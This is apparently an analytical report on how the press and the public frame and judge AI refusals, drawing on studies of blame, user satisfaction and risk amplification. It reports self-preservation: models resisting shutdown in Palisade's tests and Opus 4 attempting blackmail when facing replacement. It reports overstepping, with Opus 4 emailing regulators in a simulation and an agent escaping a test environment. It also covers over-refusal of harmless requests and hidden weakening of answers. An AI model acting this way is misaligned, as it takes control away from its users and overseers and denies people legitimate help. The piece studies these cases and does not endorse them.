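Palisade guessed that developers who train models on mathematics and coding problems "may inadvertently reward models more for circumventing obstacles" than for following instructions. Live Science, TechRepublic and The Blaze all quoted this explanation, but well below headlines about defiance or sabotage. Rosenblatt opened with a different account, in which the model was behaving normally and "simply concluded on its own" that staying alive helped it achieve its other goals. ZME Science told readers that "No bug was to blame" and wrote of a "Will to Survive".

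Both articles ruled out a malfunction, which the researchers did not know enough to do. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, they wrote that they could not say for certain why some models resisted shutdown. The title of their later journal paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), names unfinished work as the trigger, a less dramatic explanation than a will to survive. They found that the behaviour depended on how strongly and clearly the instruction to allow shutdown was worded, and that clearer instructions reduced it without eliminating it.

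The OECD's text, which an AI system wrote, calls the same event a "malfunction" and a "refusal" within two sentences. Using both words is confusing, but it may be more accurate than using either alone. A training error that teaches a model to get round its own off switch is a product fault, and it is also the kind of behaviour that worries people who fear losing control of AI. In 2008, as TechRepublic noted, the researcher Steve Omohundro warned that advanced systems might develop drives for self-preservation. Describing the event as a revolt is misleading mainly because it attributes a motive to the model.

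Each writer's remedy followed from the cause they chose. Rosenblatt argued that the test made it urgent to work on "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, a company that works on making AI systems do what they are told, and The New American described its work as "just what the doctor ordered". The company stood to benefit from the remedy Rosenblatt proposed, though the argument may still be right. *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* reports a similar suspicion after the 2026 agent break-ins, with some sceptics arguing that OpenAI gains when its technology seems frightening. The OECD's monitor classed the test as a "hazard" and not an "incident", because nobody had been harmed but somebody plausibly could be. Small Wars Journal's *Advanced OpenAI Model Caught Sabotaging Code Intended to Shut It Down* (2025)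 extended the story to military technology within a week of Palisade's announcement.

### When a report of fraud looks like spying

The conscience frame might have been common in news reports that same month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's system card, the technical document published with the model, described a test in which Opus 4 worked as an assistant in a simulated drug company. Opus 4 found that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators and falsely report three patients' deaths as unrelated to the drug. Before the simulated user could intervene, it emailed the evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration and copied in a news organisation.

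Opus 4 did this sort of thing only when the user was involved in egregious wrongdoing, the model had tools such as email or a command line, and its standing instructions encouraged boldness. In the drug company test, the instructions included "follow your conscience". Anthropic called such reporting "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that it could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. An automated search of 414 test conversations found 58 in which Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact action without direct prompting, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. That count covers drastic actions of any kind, so it doesn't measure how often the model reported people to the authorities.

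Contacting the authorities was overreach rather than refusal, since a model that only refused would have declined to help with the fraud and done nothing more. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* called it the "ratting" mode and collected complaints from X. One developer wrote "Nobody likes a rat", and another asked what kind of "surveillance state world" people were trying to build. These critics were AI developers and heavy users, some of them with rival companies, so they don't represent the public, but they would decide whether to give Claude access to their email.

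Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, had announced the finding in a way that invited readers to imagine being accused. His post described what Claude would do "if it thinks you're doing something egregiously immoral", which put the reader in the fraudster's position. It gave a faked drug trial as an example but did not mention the patients, so readers had no victim to identify with.

People give an assistant access to their files so that it can work for them. A customer who discovered that Claude had used this access to write to a regulator could easily feel betrayed, even if the regulator welcomed the email. Human whistleblowers may gain some trust because they usually risk their jobs by speaking up, but Claude wouldn't gain trust this way because it risks nothing.

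Models' mistaken refusals made the prospect of a model reporting its user more worrying. One critic asked why anyone would use such a tool when language models commonly treat recipes for spicy mayonnaise as dangerous. A model that refuses because of this mistake deprives the user of a recipe, but one with an email account and instructions to act boldly could send an accusation to the police.

Other alarming stories about Opus 4 appeared that week. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that in tests the model schemed and attempted blackmail when it faced shutdown. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* listed "autonomous whistleblowing" beside blackmail and escape attempts as troubling behaviour, which makes reporting a fraud look less admirable.

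Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context, and explained that the behaviour was not a feature and was not possible in normal use. VentureBeat corrected its article, which had also called the behaviour a "feature". Dubach, in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, blamed most of the outrage on people who had misunderstood the conditions, and cited an experiment by the programmer Simon Willison in which "pretty much all" the models tested would report fraud. Accurate accounts were not always kinder. Willison included the conditions and still wrote that Claude would "actively snitch on you". The technology publisher O'Reilly ran a friendlier article, which commended Anthropic for openly disclosing the behaviour.

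The correction may have weakened the conscience frame as well. By insisting that nobody had designed the behaviour, Anthropic in effect framed it as a malfunction, and a company can't easily defend something as good judgement after calling it a side effect. A plain refusal should be easier to present as conscience, because it doesn't disclose the user's affairs to a third party. This is an inference from the complaints, most of which were about disclosure.

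### What content analyses have counted

Before ChatGPT, the American press mostly wrote about AI as a product that worked or didn't. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. It found that 53% mentioned AI's shortcomings, while only 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or described AI as a runaway train. If an AI had refused an order that year, the press would probably have reported it as a glitch.

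After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, news articles that mentioned danger more often presented AI as its source. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, covering six months on either side of the launch. Two annotators read 400 sentences that mentioned danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other gave 31% and 67.5%. The increase came at the launch, so it does not conflict with the Dutch panel study's finding that tone hardly changed during 2023.

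As coverage grew more alarmed, the share of sentences presenting AI as a thinker or speaker fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. The count includes only sentences with "AI" itself in that role, so it would miss a headline about ChatGPT refusing something. Still, journalists can evidently make AI sound dangerous without portraying it as having a mind.

North American news is more cautious about AI than news from other regions, but much of the difference reflects its more negative coverage in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East, using AI models to identify the implied moral of each of 12,924 articles, 4,000 of which were not mainly about AI. A North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions, but a North American article on another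 subject had a 41% chance. Adjusting for this general negativity reduced the gap between North America and the other regions in cautionary morals about AI from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. The two AI models agreed only weakly to moderately on which keywords mattered most, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any particular moral.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of news from six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets most often covered malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones most often covered its social, economic and environmental effects. On that evidence, a right-leaning outlet could readily present the chikungunya block as protection against terrorists. But the same outlet could treat a limit on military use as political bias, so an outlet's politics alone won't predict how it frames refusals.

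The choice of sources may better predict how a report frames a refusal. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles quoting only people invested in the product under discussion were mainly positive, compared with 12% of articles quoting no such people. Of the articles that quoted politicians, 63% were mainly negative. After a refusal, the company is often the only party that can explain what happened, and a reporter who relies on it will probably hear that the system worked as intended or that a fix is on the way. Some reporters emphasise costs even when they quote only invested parties. New York Times journalists did so in 38% of such articles, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

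### Whether frames and wording change attitudes

Critics of phrases like "the AI refused" worry that this wording lets companies avoid blame. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, argue that making AI sound human can deflect questions about responsibility from its creators. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an older warning by Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the people whose decisions cause harm.

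In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes what people think. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of text explaining language models or recommendation systems. Half the readers of each topic got a human-like version, which said, for example, that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read about "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, leaving 815. Of these, 97 had read a third kind of text, which explicitly warned of catastrophic danger.

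Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the results were ten times as probable if the effect was real as if it was not. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. With both topics combined, the evidence favoured no difference between human-like and plain wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Human-like wording did not noticeably shift responsibility away from developers, the effect critics fear.

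For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive on the two questions closest to refusals: whether the wording changed how responsible people held the AI itself, and whether it made them fear losing control. The edited texts also described how AI works in general, and "think" is milder than "defied".

The alarming text had a clearer effect. After reading it, people had a worse view of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37), though some of the change in confidence may be because the questions about testing differed before and after. Even among these readers, fear of losing control did not clearly change. There was also some evidence that they described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards, which suggests that alarm may encourage people to use such terms more than the terms cause alarm.

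*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people read favourable or unfavourable news articles about robots that work beside humans in factories. It found a large difference in how participants rated the articles (V = 0.383, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum). This shows that readers noticed the slant, but not that it changed their minds about robots.

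None of these experiments showed participants a refusal, but they suggest that replacing "refused" with "did not comply" would have little immediate effect on opinion if the rest of the story stayed the same. Human-like wording changes only part of a frame, mainly what it implies about the cause. The alarming text in the study by Hou and colleagues also contained a statement of the problem and a call for immediate action, much as Rosenblatt's article did. A direct test would give readers the same refusal in each of the five frames and ask which remedy they would support.

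## How people judge a machine that says no

Psychologists have studied reactions to refusals in two ways. Some asked people to read a short story about what a machine did and then judge it. Others gave people a chatbot that sometimes refused to answer them and recorded how satisfied they were. The readers were fairly lenient towards a machine that declined to act, but much less lenient towards one that took the matter to someone's superior. The chatbot users disliked nearly every refusal, including sensible ones.

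### A cancelled missile strike

In the film *Eye in the Sky*, a military team is about to kill terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing when a child walks into the blast zone, and the drone pilot holds fire. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz adapted this story for a study of 720 online participants. Military and legal commanders had approved the strike, but a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system made the final decision and either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. Each participant read one version, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated how much blame it deserved from 0 to 100.

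People criticized the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but the machines more for launching. Of the people who read about the pilot, 26% thought it wrong to cancel and 15% thought it wrong to launch. For the drone and the AI combined, the figures were 20% and 28%. Blame followed the same pattern, which appeared again in a second study of 549 people that compared only the pilot and the AI. The effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

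In the later studies, people said what the agent ought to do before they learned what it did, and between 80% and 83% wanted a launch, whether a person or a machine was deciding. Malle and colleagues therefore attribute the difference in blame to the chain of command rather than to different rules for machines. A human pilot who launches is carrying out a plan that superiors have approved, which partly excuses the pilot if the child dies, while one who cancels is going against them. People seem to place a machine further outside the hierarchy, so they excuse it less for launching and blame it less for cancelling.

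A third study, with 556 people, tested this by changing each agent's place in the hierarchy. When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot shrank and was no longer statistically significant. When the pilot first checked with the commanders and received full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, though this drop narrowly missed significance. The researchers treat their explanation as tentative, which seems right.

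If the explanation holds, the reaction to a military refusal will depend partly on what people think the AI is. People who regard Claude as army equipment would probably blame it for refusing about as much as they would blame a pilot, while those who regard it as an independent adviser would probably blame it less. When people see a refusal as a revolt, however, the machine's independence alarms them. The machine in the missile story faced a dilemma that any pilot might face, which gave people little reason to fear it, so its independence may have reduced the blame.

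Participants could also disagree with a decision without condemning it. About four in five wanted a launch, yet in the first study no more than about a quarter said it was wrong to cancel. The child's presence in the story probably made them more lenient. People might judge a refusal more harshly if it didn't so clearly benefit someone, or if it defied a direct order, since the commanders in the story had only approved the strike.

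These results leave out everyone who denied that a machine could make a moral decision, which was 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of the people left out gave the machine little or no blame. In a real dispute they would still have opinions, presumably about whoever built or deployed the machine.

### A robot that lets four miners die

People blame robots more than humans for not acting when no commander is involved. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) set the dilemma in a coal mine, where a train without brakes is about to kill four miners. A repairman or an advanced repair robot can save them, but only by taking an action that will kill one other miner. In the first experiment, with 503 participants in Japan, the agent could switch the train to a side track. In the second, which compared 712 students in Japan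 with 422 people in the United States, it could open a chute and drop the other miner onto the rails. Participants rated blame on a slider from "No blame at all" to "The most blame possible".

| What the agent did | Average blame, repairman | Average blame, robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switched the track, killing one | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Left the switch alone, letting four die | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Opened the chute, killing one | 41.2 | 42.4 |
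| Left the chute shut, letting four die | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People blamed the robot and the repairman about equally for acting, but they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. The chute experiment found no sign that this differed between the two countries. The American result was not statistically significant on its own, partly because the sample was smaller, but earlier American studies with more than 3,000 participants in total had found the same pattern. The gap was wider, at nearly 17 points in both countries, among people who had said it was permissible to act and then learned that the agent did nothing.

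Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a man could not bring himself to kill a colleague, but struggle to imagine anything similar for a robot. This idea also helps to reconcile the results of the mine and missile strike experiments. In both, people seem to blame an agent less when they can think of an excuse for it. The pilot who cancels the strike has a poor excuse, because superiors had approved it, while the repairman who freezes has a good one. People don't hold the machine to the pilot's duty or give it the sympathy they give the repairman. On this account, an AI that declined to help would get less blame than a soldier who disobeyed and more than a nurse who acted on conscience, although nobody in these studies made that comparison.

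Nobody had told the robot in the mine to act, so its inaction wasn't a refusal. Participants also blamed it less for holding back than for killing one miner to save four, so the experiments don't show that people want robots to act whatever the consequences.

Both sets of experiments also asked people to judge machines that did not exist. After the chute story, the researchers showed six pictures to people who had read about the robot and asked which was closest to the robot they had imagined. All the Japanese participants and 90% of the Americans picked one, and the Japanese participants more often chose machine-like designs. Someone who reads a similar story in 2026 may picture a chatbot that once refused to answer them and judge the machine in the story by that experience.

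### Going over a commander's head

Interviews show more clearly what people object to, though they cover far fewer people. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts and showed them invented conversations with a ChatGPT-like assistant. In one, a military user asks the AI to analyse the weather and advise whether to advance. The AI does the analysis but bypasses the user and sends it to senior officers, saying, "The commander's approval is inconsequential."

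Twenty of the 28 called this bad behaviour, and five had mixed feelings, mostly because they thought the AI was putting safety first. Critics objected that it had acted without permission, ignored the chain of command or claimed an authority it should not have. One critic called it "pretty much rebellion". This AI was overreaching rather than refusing an order, and its arrogant explanation may also have lost it some support.

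Many of the complaints were simply that the AI had not delivered what the user wanted. Banks counted 17 mentions of this non-performance in this scenario, the same number as for resistance. Even more participants, 25 of the 28, condemned an assistant that answered a request for help with a paper by recommending chaos and contradiction. With so few interviews, a difference of five people means little, but uselessness offended people at least as reliably as insubordination.

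In another scenario, an AI refused a worker's request for some leisure and locked the computer's non-work functions for 48 hours so that the worker would meet a deadline. Twenty-one interviewees called this bad. The other seven were undecided, mostly because they did not know whether the worker or a manager had asked for such a system. For them, whether the lockout was acceptable could depend on who had authorised it. The sample leans liberal because few conservatives agreed to an interview, which could particularly affect answers to questions about authority.

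### Applying a rule and making one

A model that declines to write a phishing email is usually applying a rule that somebody else wrote. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call this "moral compliance" and contrast it with deciding what the rules should be. In four of their five experiments, participants read about a company that could make or save money by acting unethically and had put either an AI or a human in charge of checking its conduct. They then said how willing they were to buy from the company.

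Participants consistently preferred the company with the AI. Among 259 people who read about a maker of athletic shoes, willingness to buy averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI in charge and 4.53 with a human executive. A study of 396 Australian students found similar gaps for milk and T-shirts. The largest gap was among 299 people who read about a bank, where ratings averaged 5.24 with the AI and 4.21 with the human. Those ratings also covered how appropriate the checking was. The people in the bank study were also less likely to suspect the AI of ulterior motives, which the researchers think explains the preference.

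In a study of 601 people, Nyilasy and colleagues tested this explanation by telling some participants that the checker had previously put money ahead of ethics. They expected the AI's advantage to disappear. Participants who were told this were much less willing to buy, whether the checker was a human or an AI, but the AI's advantage stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that people are deeply convinced that humans are self-interested. People may also have preferred the AI for some other reason, such as its consistency.

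In the last experiment, 302 Americans used a scale from 0 to 100 to say whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, with higher numbers favouring the AI. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34.5 when the job was to create them. People were more open to an AI that applies rules than to one that creates them, but they still leaned slightly towards the human for both jobs. In the earlier experiments, each person had seen either the human or the AI, so they had not compared the two.

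This suggests that people will accept a refusal more readily if it applies a known rule than if it expresses the model's own moral opinion. Most refusals sound like moral opinions, since those that Li and colleagues collected cited ethics far more often than company rules. But citing the rules also draws attention to the company that wrote them, and people readily suspect companies of ulterior motives. If a refusal looks like the company's decision, the AI could quickly lose any trust it gained by seeming to want nothing for itself.

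These experiments also tested only shoppers, who might feel better about their shoes because an AI had been strict with someone else. Suppliers who stood to lose a contract under the same rules might have answered differently.

### Being refused

People who want something from a chatbot are harder to please. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with an AI's reply to each question. Some replies were true and others were false but plausible. One group saw no refusals, while others saw two or four. In half of the groups that saw refusals, the AI said only that it was unable to answer. In the other half, it also explained that it could not find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted.

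Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less so with false ones and least with refusals. On a five-point scale, refusals scored nearly two points below answers, whereas false answers scored only about three-quarters of a point below true ones. Participants also rated the false answers as less accurate, so they seem to have preferred a doubtful answer to none. Their doubts were mild, though, as the averages imply that false answers still scored about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy. Many participants probably thought they were getting something useful. Nobody had to act on the answers, and someone choosing a drug dose might value caution more.

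Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Repetition may be part of the cause, because people who met four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice. Even 1.91 is a poor score, and the group that saw two explained refusals was still slightly less satisfied across all 18 replies than the group that saw no refusals.

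Nahar and colleagues found no evidence that refusing some questions earns a system more trust in the answers it does give. People rated those answers as no more accurate than answers from a system that never refused. A developer who makes a model admit ignorance more often should therefore not expect users to notice that its remaining answers have become more reliable.

However, people in all five groups gave the system about the same final ratings for warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, whether or not it had refused. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. An occasional refusal may therefore annoy most users without changing their opinion of the product, at least in a session of about 15 minutes.

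### How the refusal is worded

The refusals in that experiment were admissions of ignorance, whereas many safety refusals imply that the user has done something wrong. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to open with an apology and then take a moral tone. When this happens, a user who asked an innocent question is lectured as well as denied an answer.

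*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared styles of refusal in a study of about 105 people. Participants found curt refusals without a justification more frustrating than informative ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger test with 480 Americans, who rated 3,840 replies between them. Each participant put questions to a set of chatbots while playing a part. A request for classic jokes, for instance, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for jokes to turn against a group of people. The reply took one of five forms:

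- a flat refusal,
- a refusal with an explanation,
- a refusal with a suggestion of something safer,
- a vague answer that gave general information and left out anything specific, which the researchers call "partial compliance",
- a full answer.

People preferred the full answer whichever role they played. Of the four ways of withholding help, the vague answer was received best and the flat refusal worst, with explained and redirecting refusals in between. The vague answer lowered ratings such as satisfaction and helpfulness less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

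The part people played made very little difference overall. Surprisingly, people playing a malicious part, who knew their request was harmful, took a justified refusal worse than people playing an innocent part took a mistaken one. Zheng and colleagues could not check how seriously anyone played the part, so this comparison may be unreliable. They also found that people's views of what was ethically appropriate depended heavily on what the chatbot had just done. If that holds outside the laboratory, people may judge whether a request was acceptable partly by the model's reply, and a model that refuses harmless requests could lead its users to think those requests were suspect.

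Vague answers look like an easy way to avoid a bad reaction partly because users may not realise the model has withheld anything. A vague answer that hides what it leaves out is more like the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 than like an open refusal. Those limits caused no complaints until people found out about them. Participants in the experiment rated each reply immediately and never learned what it had left out.

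### What users do after a refusal

Ratings may not predict behaviour, so some researchers have studied what users of real chatbots do. On Chatbot Arena, people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In Stefan Pasch's 2025 analysis of about 50,000 such votes, cited by Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*, replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary replies. The gap was smaller when the request was very sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the question.

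These votes overstate the harm somewhat. Chatbot Arena users usually see a refusal beside another model's answer, which few users have in daily life. The requests that models refuse also differ from those they answer, and the comparison did not correct for this.

Kireyev got around the second problem by using the fact that a model can refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. In one pair of conversations, two users sent identical requests for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who continued. By comparing many conversations that began with very similar prompts, Kireyev estimated how much a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message. The data came from two public collections of chats with 15 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024.

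Thirteen estimates were precise enough to use. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and later versions of GPT-4 showed smaller drops. For one older model, refused users were 21 points less likely than answered users to send another message, but the estimated effect of the refusal was only 3 points and not clearly different from zero. Users who send risky prompts are apparently more likely to leave anyway, so a company that looked only at the raw numbers could badly overestimate how much its refusals drive users away.

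Some users stayed to argue. After refusals by GPT-3.5 in a sample rich in risky prompts, 78% of the next messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the request. About 17% used tricks to get round the model's safety training, compared with 5% after it complied. Staying therefore does not show that a user was satisfied, and leaving may only mean that they went to another chatbot. Kireyev warns that enthusiasts and testers are over-represented in these collections, so the figures should not be applied directly to ordinary customers.

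Kireyev compared terse and long refusals for only one model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Both drove users away, but terse refusals had a larger effect (16.6 points against 9.6). This agrees with the experiments on wording. Users dislike a refusal less when it comes with an explanation, but they still dislike it, which matters to developers who train their models on user ratings.

### What makes the judgement harsher

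The best-supported causes of a bad reaction are refusing without explanation and refusing often. Both happen in practice: Claude Opus 5.5 has refused requests without explanation, and Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology filter. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explanations no longer helped when the AI refused 22% of questions, so better wording would probably have done little for biologists using Fable 5. Anthropic's decision to loosen the filter was more promising.

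People also judge a machine more harshly when it oversteps its role, though the evidence comes mainly from Banks's interviews. This may explain why developers reacted so angrily to the news that Claude Opus 4 had emailed a regulator in a test. A plain refusal is less likely to seem like overstepping because the model doesn't take anything over. But people may still see it as overstepping if they think deciding whether to comply was never the model's job, as a commander might if a planning tool declined to plan.

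The evidence on visible intent is less clear. People can hold a machine responsible without thinking it feels anything. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate real AI systems alongside animals, objects and institutions. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But they gave a self-driving Tesla about as much moral responsibility as a chimpanzee, the highest score of any AI. A corporation scored higher than the car, which suggests that people will mostly blame a machine's maker when they can blame either one.

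People may judge a refusal less harshly when the machine seems to intend to protect someone, and more harshly when it seems to intend to take charge. In the missile study, the machine that seemed more independent was blamed less for cancelling, while the assistant that told a commander his approval did not matter was blamed heavily. None of these experiments compared a refusal that people believed was deliberate with an identical one they believed was a fault, so whether people blame principled and accidental refusals differently remains largely untested.

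The size of the loss from a refusal probably matters most, and researchers know least about it. Nahar's participants experienced real refusals, but they lost only the answer to a general-knowledge question and got paid anyway. The people in the missile study, who were paid 35 cents for about three and a half minutes, considered a possible massacre, but the victims were fictional. No study here comes close to testing a real refusal by an AI system that left somebody's relative dead.

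The mine experiments suggest how people might judge a fatal refusal. Compared with the repairman, the robot was judged most harshly by people who thought it permissible to act, who were also the most likely to see its inaction as a mistake. After a fatal refusal, almost everyone would know the outcome and many would see the refusal as a mistake, even if the model had good reason to decline given the information it had. A doctor who had refused could tell the family what she had been afraid of. A family that received only an error code would find it much harder to imagine an excuse, and the company would have to supply one.

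## How a single refusal can become a public issue

A refusal that harmed nobody could end up on the front page while thousands of more harmful ones go unreported, even though a family harmed by a refusal would have an obvious reason to contact a newspaper. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) studied this kind of mismatch in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asking why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions.

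One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in the United States. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, and the whole nuclear industry then faced stricter regulation and more public opposition.

### From an event to its ripples

In this framework, amplification starts with an event or a report of one. Kasperson and colleagues use the term "amplification stations" for the people and organisations that then pass the news on, including scientists, public agencies, the news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station selects part of what it receives, interprets it and sends on a changed version, which can make the risk seem larger or smaller. These changes can build up quickly. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed a message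 about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk came to seem greater as the message was retold.

The user is usually the first to spread news of an AI refusal, perhaps by posting a screenshot. The company, a rival company, a reporter and a politician might then spread it further. News is more likely to cause alarm if there is a lot of it, experts dispute it, someone dramatises it or it carries a powerful symbol. AI refusals already have such a symbol in HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which politely declines to open a door for an astronaut.

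People then decide what the event means and respond, and their response can affect parties who had nothing to do with it. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by over 25%. An AI company that welcomes a competitor's embarrassing refusal could make the same mistake, because a hospital manager who reads about the refusal may cancel a trial of any company's model.

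A response can also increase the original danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutting down and restarting are the riskiest phases of running a reactor. Similarly, a developer might hurriedly retrain a model to refuse less, and the model might then begin to help with dangerous requests.

Kasperson and colleagues thought that amplified reactions could be reasonable. Technical estimates usually count deaths and damage but leave out other things people reasonably care about, such as whether the managers of a hazard are competent. A strong public reaction can correct that omission. This is a more favorable view of the public than that of moral panic theory, but the framework is also harder to test, because almost any reaction can count as a correction. Its creators called it "fledgling" and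 left open whether it would ever predict which events people react to.

### Which refusals look like a warning

The framework's most useful concept for forecasting is "signal value", the degree to which an event seems to warn of worse to come. A train crash can kill many people without causing much public alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may alarm them far more if they conclude that nobody understands or controls the hazard.

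Kasperson and colleagues listed five kinds of event with high signal value. The last column of this table gives AI events that people could interpret the same way.

| Event | What people may conclude | A comparable AI event |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists report that industrial chemicals are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared | A model interferes with its own shutdown in a test |
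| Officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risk | Users learn that Claude Fable 5 has been quietly weakening its answers |
| Waste spreads beyond a disposal site | The managers are not in control | An AI agent gets out of its test environment |
| Scientists argue over whether a study is valid | The experts do not understand the hazard | Researchers cannot establish why a model refused |
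| Regulators describe a contaminant as a low risk compared with others | The managers do not care about the people harmed | A company answers a complaint by pointing out how rare such errors are |

An ordinary over-refusal has little signal value because users already know that chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as requests for recipes. A refusal should alarm people more when the system is unfamiliar, when nobody can explain what happened and when the same system does more important work elsewhere. An AI agent that stopped halfway through scheduling a hospital's operations would meet all three conditions, even if staff finished the schedule by hand and no patient was harmed.

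None of these conditions depends on whether the refusal was principled. A deliberate refusal that a company can explain may worry people less than a harmless fault it can't explain. But explanations can also backfire. If Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 5.5 refused questions about its own autonomy because of the order of two sentences, the explanation would have weakened the idea that the model was rebelling, but some readers would have concluded that nobody knows what else sentence order might affect.

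### Why most refusals go unnoticed

Attenuation is the opposite process, in which people pay a risk less attention than its harm justifies. Kasperson and colleagues cited smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. They considered some attenuation necessary, because nobody could get through a day while worrying about every hazard.

Almost all AI refusals go no further than the user. The user rephrases the request, tries another chatbot or gives up, and usually loses only a few minutes. Someone whose question sounded suspicious may also be too embarrassed to post the exchange. Even if they post it, a reporter has little to write about unless the refusal is funny, frightening or connected to a larger dispute.

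Attention to single cases can hide serious harm that is spread across many people. If a filter stops an AI system from explaining lab results to thousands of people, a few may see a doctor too late, but no single case will look like an AI story. The people affected may not know that others had the same problem. The company can see the total but has no strong reason to publicise it. A politician who relied on news reports would probably worry too much about AI systems rebelling and not enough about bad filters.

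### More scrutiny, more stories

In the 1960s the British criminologist Leslie Wilkins argued that condemning a behaviour can increase it. An intolerant society treats more acts as crimes and punishes offenders more harshly. The offenders feel cut off from respectable society, turn to each other and offend more, which makes society even less tolerant. Cohen drew on this idea, known as deviancy amplification, to explain the Mods and Rockers.

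The middle of Wilkins's loop does not apply to a language model. A young man who reads that he is a thug may decide to act like one, but press coverage does not make Claude resentful, and what a model has learned usually stays fixed until its developer updates it. An agent that searches the web could read stories about itself, but it would not have to keep living among people who shun it.

People still carry out their part of the loop. After a famous refusal, users will try the same request, and reporters will look for other examples. Both groups may also start to describe crashes and misunderstood requests as defiance, much as Wilkins's intolerant society counts more acts as crimes. Developers can break the loop by changing the product, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology filter.

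Closer press scrutiny can increase the number of stories about AI refusals even if the systems' behavior doesn't change. Suppose that AI systems carry out 100 million tasks a day and that one in 10 million ends in a dramatic refusal. That gives ten dramatic refusals a day. If reporters notice 1% of them, the public reads one story every ten days. If reporters look harder and notice 20%, the public reads two stories a day.

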